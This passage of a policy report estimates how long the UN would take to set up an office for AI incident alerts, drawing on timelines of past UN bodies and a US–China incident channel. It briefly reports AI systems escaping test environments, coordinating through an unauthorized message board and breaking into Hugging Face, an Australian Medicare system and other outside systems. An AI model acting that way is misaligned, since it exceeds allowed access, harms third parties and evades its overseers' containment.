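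Late budget approval held up UNAIDS in its last few months of preparation. At ODET, however, the budget procedure took 46 days from the Secretary-General's proposal to the Assembly's vote, and its effect was to reduce the office's size by ten posts. Delay is more likely when a body depends on voluntary contributions and the money doesn't arrive, as happened to IRENA in 2010.

Slow hiring held back both UNAIDS and IRENA. The AI panel avoided the UN's hiring system by using unpaid experts and borrowed staff, but it still took six months to hold its first meeting because its members had to be selected.

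### How long the UN takes to fill a post

The United Nations measures how long the Secretariat takes to recruit for posts from mid-level professional to director, and for the more senior field service posts.

| Measure | Average days |
|---|---|
| Target | 120 |
| All recruitment, 2021 | 182 |
| All recruitment, 2022 | 157 |
| All recruitment, 2023 | 162 |
| Field missions, 2019 | 109 |
| Field missions, 2023 | 134 |
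| Candidate chosen from a roster, 2023 | 94 |

Choosing someone from a roster of pre-assessed candidates cuts hiring time by about 40 per cent and is the only route in the table that beat the target in 2023. But field missions may use rosters freely, and their average hiring time still rose by 25 days in four years. A roster also helps a new office only if it includes people with the right skills. The Secretariat has been writing new job profiles for work such as cybersecurity and data protection, but it also has more than 450 older profiles to update or simplify, most of them outdated.

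Moving people who already work for the UN can be even slower. In the first round of a new scheme for rotating staff between duty stations, 1,348 people volunteered, 375 were eligible and 78 moved. Processing took 253 days against a target of 90. The scheme wasn't designed to staff a new office, but it suggests that a new body should try to take over a whole unit, because recruiting existing staff one at a time could easily be slower than advertising the posts.

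The Secretariat is overhauling its selection system and expects to finish at the end of 2026. According to OIOS, eight of the overhaul's nine projects were under way in January 2025 and one had not begun, and the responsible managers blamed a lack of resources. The Joint Inspection Unit has also called for UN organizations to accept one another's recent reference and background checks, which would spare a new office from repeating them.

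Job cuts could speed up or slow down hiring. A staff representative told the Fifth Committee in February 2026 that the UN had lost nearly 3,000 posts in the past year (UN Transcripts, *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting*, 2026, an automatic record). A new office might find experienced people looking for work, but it might also face a hiring freeze or be told to take displaced staff whose skills don't fit.

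### The Global Fund, 2001 to 2002

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a useful check on these findings because it dealt with the same epidemic as UNAIDS but opened much faster. It is a Geneva-based foundation outside the UN that pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries.

GAO's *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis, and Malaria Has Been Established* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, gives most of the dates for the fund's creation. The G8 group of large economies discussed a fund at Okinawa in July 2000. Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for its creation in April 2001 and announced it at a special session of the General Assembly in June. A working group of about 40 representatives from governments, charities, companies and UN bodies then designed it. According to the Global Fund's *Transitional Working Group*, it met only three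 times, though it also consulted people in four regions.

The Fund's board first met on 28 and 29 January 2002 and called for proposals. By the March deadline it had received 322 from 101 countries. In April it awarded $378 million over two years to 40 programmes and chose its first executive director.

The lead time from Annan's call to the first grants was about a year, the same as UNEP's and less than half that of UNAIDS. It was about 21 months if counted from Okinawa. Both figures would be longer if they ran until money reached a project, which had not happened by the end of May 2002.

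The Fund had several of the conditions that helped in the seven cases. Donors had pledged $1.9 billion by the first board meeting, according to the Fund's announcement, carried on a US government page (International Information Programs, *Global Anti-Disease Fund Ready for Business*, 2002). UN organizations and governments lent the staff for the interim secretariat, so nobody had to recruit a team before work could begin. The Fund also used WHO's personnel and contract rules, whereas IRENA later had to write its own.

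The Global Fund didn't have a permanent leader until the day it made its first grants, which weakens the case for appointing one early. AIDS prompted the creation of both the Fund and UNAIDS, so the crisis alone can't explain the difference in how long they took to set up. The epidemic was larger by 2001, when it killed about three million people, and that must have added to the pressure on donors. But the Fund also had an easier task. It gave money to other organizations and hired firms to check how they spent it, while UNAIDS had to get six agencies to work together. In April 2003 the Fund had 63 staff, fewer than UNAIDS had seven years earlier, and had approved grants in 81 countries.

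### The evidence mechanism for Syria, 2016 to 2017

On 21 December 2016 the General Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) to collect and preserve evidence of serious crimes in Syria for use in later trials. Russia had vetoed six Security Council resolutions on the conflict since 2011, so supporters took the idea to the Assembly, where no state has a veto. The vote was 105 to 15 with 52 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism to Assist in the Investigation and Prosecution* (2016).

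That result suggests that accepting a majority can be faster than waiting for consensus. In the seven cases, governments usually waited until everyone could accept a text. The Syria mechanism's supporters settled for a majority and got their founding decision without that wait.

The next steps were mixed:

1. The Assembly gave the Secretary-General 20 working days to write the terms of reference, and he issued them on 19 January 2017.
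2. A week later the UN said he would name a head by the end of February, as Impunity Watch (2017) reported.
3. On 27 February UN officials told governments that they needed $4 million to $6 million at once and about $13 million a year. They wanted to know what each government would give, and when, before appointing anyone (United Nations (2017)).
4. The Secretary-General appointed Catherine Marchi-Uhel, a French judge, on 3 July, according to a paper from the research service of the German Bundestag.
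5. In a report dated 16 August he described the mechanism as "now becoming operational", in the summary on IIIM's *Founding Documents*.

Despite its reputation for speed, the body therefore took just under eight months from the vote to start work, somewhat longer than the median of six. The lawyers wrote its terms of reference in under a month, but it inherited no staff from a predecessor and had no guaranteed money, and the lack of money held up its leader for four months. When Marchi-Uhel first briefed the Assembly in April 2018, 38 countries and the European Union had pledged about $11 million towards a budget of $14 million, according to Human Rights Watch (2018).

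### The Emergency Platform that governments never approved

In September 2021 Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for global crises, such as a pandemic or a collapse of food supplies. It would be a set of agreed procedures, not a permanent body, that let him bring together governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and experts as soon as a crisis was large enough. Anwarul Chowdhury, a former UN official, thought it could be used for AI. He told IPS's *Does Artificial Intelligence Need a Regulatory UN Watchdog?* (2023) that AI was undoubtedly such a crisis, and that waiting for the 2024 summit to discuss regulation would be too late.

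The proposal should have moved quickly. It needed no treaty, headquarters or permanent staff, and the summit gave it a deadline. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had just shown why it might be useful. Shortly before the summit, Hoffman (2024) wrote in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* that most member states valued the idea and that governments would agree to some type of coordination mechanism.

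They agreed to less than that. The idea remained in three revisions of the Pact for the Future between May and August 2024, but under the final text, which the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* reproduces, the Secretary-General only has to "consider approaches" to a stronger response. He must stay within his existing authority, consult member states and avoid duplicating the work of other UN bodies. Officials set up an internal team in the spring of 2025 and wrote a short paper by the summer. They planned to consult governments in the last quarter of the year, four years after the proposal.

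The phrase "within existing authorities," which rules out new powers, suggests that the platform stalled because of the power it would have given the Secretary-General. Under Hoffman's account of the plan, the Secretary-General would consult the presidents of the Assembly and the Security Council, among others, but the decision to activate the platform would be his. Governments would have been granting him that authority in advance, for crises nobody could yet describe.

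A second explanation is that governments were worried about different things. According to an article from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, Western countries focused on traditional security after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while developing countries were struggling with debt. Global risks in general had few advocates. The Secretary-General could also call people together without a new procedure, as he had done in 2022 with a group on food, energy and finance. A government that disliked the plan could therefore reasonably say the UN already had what it needed.

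The platform is hard to explain with a simple list of conditions that speed up a new body. It had most of those conditions, but no government was prepared to fight for it. It also involved control, the one subject that had slowed down UNAIDS and the AI panel.

### How far to trust the comparison

Six completed cases are very few for testing eleven possible causes, and the causes tend to occur together. UNEP had a deadline, a draft, a leader, a promise of money and an experienced staff, so nobody can say how long it would have taken with only four of them. IRENA had a treaty, no predecessor body and an unlucky choice of first head, so delays that seem to come from the treaty may have come from the other two.

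Comparing similar bodies helps a little in identifying what affects speed. UNAIDS and the Global Fund were both set up to fight AIDS, and UNAIDS and UN Women were both created by resolutions that combined the work of existing units. But each pair differs in other ways, and the decade alone could affect how long the process took, since the UN's budget and hiring rules changed between most of these cases.

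The more serious bias is that all seven bodies got as far as a founding decision, which many proposals never do. Governments dropped the merger of INSTRAW and UNIFEM in the 1990s, declined to turn UNEP into a full agency in 2012, left the AI office out of the Compact in 2024 and reduced the Emergency Platform to a study. Adding these four to the six completed cases, as proposals that never started work, raises the median lead time from 34 months to 58. With two more failures, half of the proposals would never have started work.

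The choice of these four failures is arbitrary, and a full list would be far longer. A government's new proposal could also fail, so the 34-month median is better read as the time it takes to create a body if the proposal succeeds.

The same bias affects the evidence on causes. UNEP's creation doesn't by itself show that summit deadlines help, because the Emergency Platform had a summit too. The evidence is strongest for inheriting staff, partly because the mechanism is clear: people who already have contracts and desks don't need to be recruited. The evidence is decent for having a committed sponsor, but thin for thresholds and early leaders.

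### Does speed cost authority or money later?

Some people would argue that the speed of the fastest cases isn't worth it. In their view, supporters get quick agreement by asking governments for very little, so the new body begins with voluntary funding, weak powers and vague rules, and then can't do its job.

The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group led by Canada and France, launched in 2020 with 15 members. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), its founders attracted governments by suggesting that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and staff turnover was high as a result. The founders also left its purpose unclear. Many of its experts expected to recommend policy, while several governments insisted that it should only produce practical tools. In 2024 it merged into the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich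 countries. Brookings concludes that a new international body should have at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

The Global Fund opened quickly by borrowing WHO's systems, and the drawback was smaller. WHO had to clear many of the Fund's decisions, which delayed contracts with its local agents by up to eight weeks, according to GAO. Money was a bigger worry, because by April 2003 the Fund had less than $300 million for its third round of grants, after approving $884 million in the second.

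These examples don't show that going slower would have helped. Governments discussed UN Women for nearly four years and then gave it less money than its founders had hoped for. ODET had the longest lead time of all and received only six posts. If speed made bodies weak, these two should have been the strongest. A better explanation is that governments are reluctant to pay for new bodies or give them power, and that supporters can avoid arguing over money and power whether they move quickly or slowly.

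A new body can also survive a modest start. Siegele points out in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* that CERN, the European physics laboratory, began in unused university offices in Copenhagen, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency worked from a hotel in Vienna until 1979.

The objection is right about shortcuts on powers but wrong about shortcuts on funding, which is easier to fix later. The Assembly had promised to revisit the Syria mechanism's funding, and on 27 December 2019, three years and six days after creating it, moved the mechanism onto the UN's regular budget. Powers have proved much harder to add. As Human Rights Watch noted, the mechanism still had to seek access to Syrian territory after it opened, because a majority vote in the Assembly could not compel Syria to admit its investigators. UNEP was also still a programme, not an agency, forty years after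 the Stockholm conference.

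## How long a UN office for AI alerts would take

On 23 November 2026, just over five weeks before the end of his term, António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados co-hosted. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help with these measures.

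The list did not include an office to receive reports of AI incidents, but Guterres said that greater openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

A year would be quick for setting up a UN office for AI alerts. After their leaders had agreed to create the AI panel, governments needed eleven months just to settle its terms of reference.

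A new Secretary-General will take office in January 2027, but governments hadn't chosen one by 24 November, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls building on Guterres's AI initiatives a key task for his successor. The successor could assign a few people to handle AI alerts with a single decision, but will also have to fill senior posts and deal with the rest of UN80.

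Governments are paying more attention to AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

That same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France convened the meeting as Council president. It argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

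Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China responded by taking the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research group at New York University.

The United States could veto any Security Council resolution to create the office. It can be outvoted in the General Assembly, as it was over the AI panel's members. But an alerting office would depend on American cooperation far more than the panel does, because many of the incidents it needed to know about would happen at American companies.

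The US government announced an incident channel with China within three days of Kratsios's speech, so it evidently doesn't object to exchanging warnings as such. An office that only passed on information might meet less US resistance than one with a say in how companies test or release their models.

### Fewer posts and less money

The UN80 reforms and the cash shortage have made new posts harder to get. The regular budget fell about 7 per cent, from $3.72 billion for 2025 to $3.45 billion for 2026, and governments eliminated 21 per cent of posts.

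Even approved posts may stay empty if the UN runs short of cash and freezes recruitment again. An alert desk is particularly vulnerable to a freeze because one unfilled post can leave several shifts a week unstaffed.

If a government proposed an office in January 2027, the office would have to wait for funding until the next main budget round in December 2027, unless the General Assembly approved money for it separately or donors paid.

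### Has anyone proposed an alerting office?

As of early December 2026, no government or UN body appears to have formally proposed a UN office for AI alerts. The closest official idea came in 2024, when the UN's advisory body on AI suggested voluntary sharing of incident information, but governments left even that out of the 2025 resolution.

Three of the experts and executives who briefed the Security Council in September asked for something closer to an AI alerts office. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about threats.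 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

Together they described much of an alerting office's job. But none of them represents a government, and a reporting system could exist without a UN office. Bengio co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, but the panel doesn't make recommendations. So nobody has yet made the proposal from which to count the time to a working office. The calendar dates below are based on a proposal being made on 1 January 2027.

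### How the estimates work

The estimates divide the task into five parts: getting a mandate, securing money, finding a head, staffing the office around the clock, and agreeing on reporting by states and companies. Each figure is the number of months that one part adds to the total, so finding a head adds nothing if it happens while the budget committees are still working.

The low figures are optimistic but have some basis in past cases. The central figures are reasonable for planning, and the high figures assume slow progress but not the worst imaginable. A "J" in the tables marks a figure that rests wholly or partly on judgement. A total that uses only low figures is close to the fastest possible result, because every step would have to go well.

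**Agreed reporting** is in place once governments have agreed what counts as a serious incident and how soon to report it, and have arranged for their companies to report such incidents. The fastest precedent followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986. Governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, opened it for signature five months after the accident and had it in force by 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to pass on the warnings.

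The central estimates use slower cases. Governments took a median of twenty months to agree on the five UN bodies, and the AI panel's terms alone took eleven months. The estimates then allow each government a year to make arrangements at home, a figure based on judgement. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at July's dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Many of them would presumably first have to decide which ministry should receive a warning.

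For the high case there is no date, because governments may never agree.

### A desk inside ODET

The quickest option is a small desk in ODET, the UN's digital office. The Secretary-General would add alerts to its tasks, and donors would fund the desk.

Covering one seat day and night for a year takes 8,760 hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week, with nine weeks off for leave, public holidays, illness and training, works 1,720 hours a year, so the seat needs just over five people. Adding a head and a technical specialist who can question developers would bring the desk to seven people, more than ODET's original core staff.

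For 2025 the Assembly gave ODET $1,543,000, including running costs, or about $257,000 for each of its six posts. At that rate the desk would cost about $1.8 million a year. The technology envoy raised about $1.35 million a year for his whole office.

| Part | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 1 (J) | 3 | 12 | Low: the Secretary-General reassigns staff. Central: ODET, from the Compact to its opening. High: the technology envoy, from the 2019 panel to Guterres's roadmap |
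| Money | 0 | 4 | 10 (J) | Low: the Global Fund, which had pledges in advance. Central: the Syria mechanism's delay. High: the same delay plus half a year's spending freeze, as at IRENA |
| Head | 0 | 0 | 5 | Low and central: ODET's existing head. High: UNAIDS |
| Staff on duty | 3 | 8 (J) | 15 (J) | Low: hiring from a UN roster. Central: the 2023 average for selection, plus three months for notice and training. High: a year to hire, plus the same three months |
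| **Desk on duty** | **4** | **15** | **42** | |
| Further wait for agreed reporting | 6 | 32 (J) | No agreement | Low: the nuclear convention. Central: 20 months to agree a resolution and 12 for national arrangements. High: the incident sharing dropped in 2025 |
| **Desk with agreed reporting** | **10** | **47** | **No date** | |

Hiring takes up more than half of the time in the central estimate for getting the desk on duty. The desk could open sooner if it borrowed experts from governments, as the Global Fund did for its first staff. It could also start with limited hours. ODET already has people in New York and Geneva, which are six hours apart. If both offices worked from nine to five, together they would cover fourteen hours each weekday, or 70 of the week's 168 hours. Someone would have to be on call for the other 98 hours.

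A willing donor could shorten the wait for money. France is a plausible one. It called the Security Council meeting and promotes the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed, according to allAfrica. AI companies could also easily afford to fund the desk, but it shouldn't rely on a company for salaries when it has to check that company's account of its own incident.

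The Secretary-General would need to define the mandate carefully, because governments refused to approve Guterres's Emergency Platform, and ITU and UNESCO are protective of their own work on AI. Three months allows some time to consult them. A desk that warns governments and leaves every decision to them should be easier to accept than the platform was, though a government might still complain if an alert concerned one of its companies.

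### A new office approved by the General Assembly

The second option is a separate Secretariat office with its own mandate and regular-budget posts. It would be harder for a later Secretary-General to close, and it wouldn't need donors to pay its core salaries.

| Part | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 6 | 20 | 44 | Low: UNEP. Central: the median for the five UN bodies. High: UN Women |
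| Money | 0 | 4 | 12 | Low: ODET, whose money came with its approval. Central: the wait from a late-August resolution to the December budget. High: missing a main budget round |
| Head | 0 | 0 | 5 | Low: UNEP. Central: UN Women, whose head arrived during other preparations. High: UNAIDS |
| Staff on duty | 6 | 9 | 15 (J) | Low: UNEP and UN Women. Central: UNAIDS, which had half its posts filled nine months after hiring began. High: as for the ODET desk |
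| **Office on duty** | **12** | **33** | **76** | |
| Further wait for agreed reporting | 0 (J) | 10 (J) | No agreement | Low: the founding resolution settles the terms. Central: 11 months for the terms and 12 for national arrangements, partly while the office is hiring. High: as for the ODET desk |
| **Office with agreed reporting** | **12** | **43** | **No date** | |

The low total depends on timing as well as goodwill. UNEP's six months ended in December, when the Assembly was also settling the budget. If the AI office were proposed in January, six months would end in July, and it might then have to wait for the December budget to get its posts.

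In the central case, the Assembly would adopt the resolution around September 2028 and fund the office that December, and the office would be on duty in October 2029. This timeline roughly matches the earlier comparison, in which the six completed bodies had a median lead time of 34 months.

The office's supporters could save time by accepting a majority vote, as the Syria mechanism's supporters did. They would probably win the vote, but the United States could then refuse to cooperate. Taking longer to reach consensus might be worthwhile for this office, because an outvoted government doesn't have to pass on anything its companies tell it.

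Delegates may also be tempted to promise that the office will be supported "within existing resources", as they did for the AI panel. That can work for unpaid experts who choose when to meet, but an office that needs night shifts can't run that way for long.

### A treaty-based organization

The third option is an organization whose members accept a legal duty to report serious incidents. Unlike the Assembly, the negotiators couldn't leave the reporting terms until later, because those terms would be the main reason to have a treaty.

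| Part | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate (treaty signed) | 10 | 31 (J) | 55 (J) | Low: IRENA. Central: the median for the five UN bodies, plus the time for the AI panel's terms. High: UN Women, plus the same time for terms |
| Money | 0 (J) | 5 | 17 | Low: a sponsor pays from the start. Central: IRENA's first interim budget. High: waiting for entry into force, which took IRENA 17 months |
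| Head | 0 | 0 | 5 | Low and central: IRENA, which chose a head when it approved its first budget. High: UNAIDS |
| Staff on duty | 9 | 15 (J) | 21 | Low: UNAIDS, which borrowed WHO's administration. Central: between UNAIDS and IRENA. High: IRENA |
| **Organization on duty** | **19** | **51** | **98** | |
| Further wait for agreed reporting | 0 (J) | 0 (J) | No agreement | Low and central: states ratify while the organization is hiring. High: important states stay out |
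| **Organization with agreed reporting** | **19** | **51** | **No date** | |

IRENA and WAICO each had a signed treaty within a year, but they required little of their members and could start with whichever governments were willing. An alerting treaty without the United States wouldn't cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and one without China wouldn't cover the developers of the strongest open models. A low ratification threshold wouldn't solve this, because three small states could bring the treaty into force within months but would have few incidents to report.

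### The three options compared

With a proposal on 1 January 2027, the central estimates give the following dates:

| Option | Months until someone is on duty (low, central, high) | Central date | Central date with agreed reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk in ODET | 4, 15, 42 | April 2028 | December 2030 |
| New Secretariat office | 12, 33, 76 | October 2029 | August 2030 |
| Treaty-based organization | 19, 51, 98 | April 2031 | April 2031 |

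The three options differ by three years in how soon someone would be on duty, but by only eight months in how soon states and companies would agree to report. The second gap is small partly because all three estimates use the same cases for how long governments take to agree. A small gap is still plausible, because any of the options would need the same governments to answer the same awkward questions about what to disclose.

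The ODET desk would work for 32 months without agreed reporting, which could make it look useless. But its staff could gain experience in that time, and governments could negotiate a permanent office. If they started negotiating as soon as the desk was proposed, instead of after it opened, agreed reporting could come 15 months earlier, in September 2029.

### Compared with the pace of AI

Incidents that a UN office would handle are already happening. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized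 message board and broke into Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel later examined the July case.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed them over six weeks, between 30 July and 9 September. On the central estimate, the ODET desk would need eight months just to hire and train its staff.

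In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the central estimate, the ODET desk would open a month after that date, and the other two options would open much later. OpenAI may miss this target, but it also reported that it had met its earlier goal of an automated research intern.

Many experts expect slower AI progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) said 2047. Even the high estimate for the treaty organization, March 2035, is more than a decade earlier.

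The survey's milestone is much more demanding than OpenAI's, so the two aren't directly comparable. Neither is a good deadline for setting up an alerting office. A government could have used a warning in July 2026 about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though those agents were far from outperforming professionals in every occupation.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have chosen an incident line, which is smaller than a UN office and could start sooner. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported that American and Chinese teams discussed AI in the days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. US officials announced plans for the line before the two presidents met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

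On 25 and 26 September, the US and Chinese governments published their agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

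The US-China alert channel has no known start date. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the coming dialogue would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Six days later, EconoTimes reported that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert.

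Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The presidents were expected to meet once more at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is working.

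The best-known precedent is the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, which opened on 30 August 1963, ten weeks after they agreed to it on 20 June. By 5 December 2026, ten weeks had already passed since the agreement on the AI channel. A start by the end of March 2027, six months after the agreement, still seems reasonable, but that is a judgement based mostly on how little the two governments need to build. Both have duty officers who work at night, so they have to choose which ones to use, connect them and agree on when to call.

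Agreeing on when to call may be the difficult part. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack unless governments share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hold back even that.

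The channel would also leave out the UN's other 191 member states. For example, an American company's model entered an Australian government system, and an alert between Washington and Beijing would not have reached Canberra. A UN desk could fill that gap if the two governments agreed to copy it in on warnings that affected other countries, but they haven't said that they would.

### Is the office really the slow part?

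A sceptic could reasonably say that these timelines cover the wrong task, because an office with seven people and a telephone isn't hard to organize. It takes years to persuade governments and companies to report embarrassing and commercially sensitive failures, and until they do, the people on duty will have little to pass on.

The Australian case supports this. OpenAI's model entered the Medicare system in June, and Australia's prime minister disclosed it on 23 September, about three months later. The United States and China, the two most powerful AI states, also still have to settle the basic questions. A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists them in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government doesn't comply.

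Older UN systems have had the same trouble. The World Health Organization, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency all use countries' own risk assessments. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs points out in The Global Observatory that such reports can be late or incomplete, and vary greatly in quality. In 1995, WHO's members asked for a revision of their rules on reporting disease outbreaks. They adopted it in 2005, and it came into force in 2007.

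WHO didn't wait for those rules. From 1997 it used a Canadian system that searched news reports for signs of outbreaks, and its staff then asked the governments concerned what was happening. An AI desk could begin similarly, with public information and whatever people volunteered. It would gain experience of real cases, which should also help governments decide what is worth reporting. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary says that without a record of cases, nobody can work out how the risks are changing.

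Public information alone would not be enough, because a desk that relied only on the news would have learned about the Medicare incident on the same day as everyone else.

Volunteered reports are more promising, especially from victims. A developer has reasons to stay quiet about an agent that has escaped, while the company it broke into usually wants help and may want to warn others. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the detailed records of what an agent did. A desk that received such a record from a victim could check it with the developer and warn other companies and governments within days. It would need a public address, people who can read the record and enough credibility for the developer to answer, none of which requires a treaty.

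The objection therefore applies much more to achieving complete coverage than to making a useful start. Without agreed reporting, the desk would hear mainly from victims who had noticed an attack and from companies willing to admit a failure. After a quiet month, its staff could not tell whether there had been no serious incidents or whether nobody had reported them.
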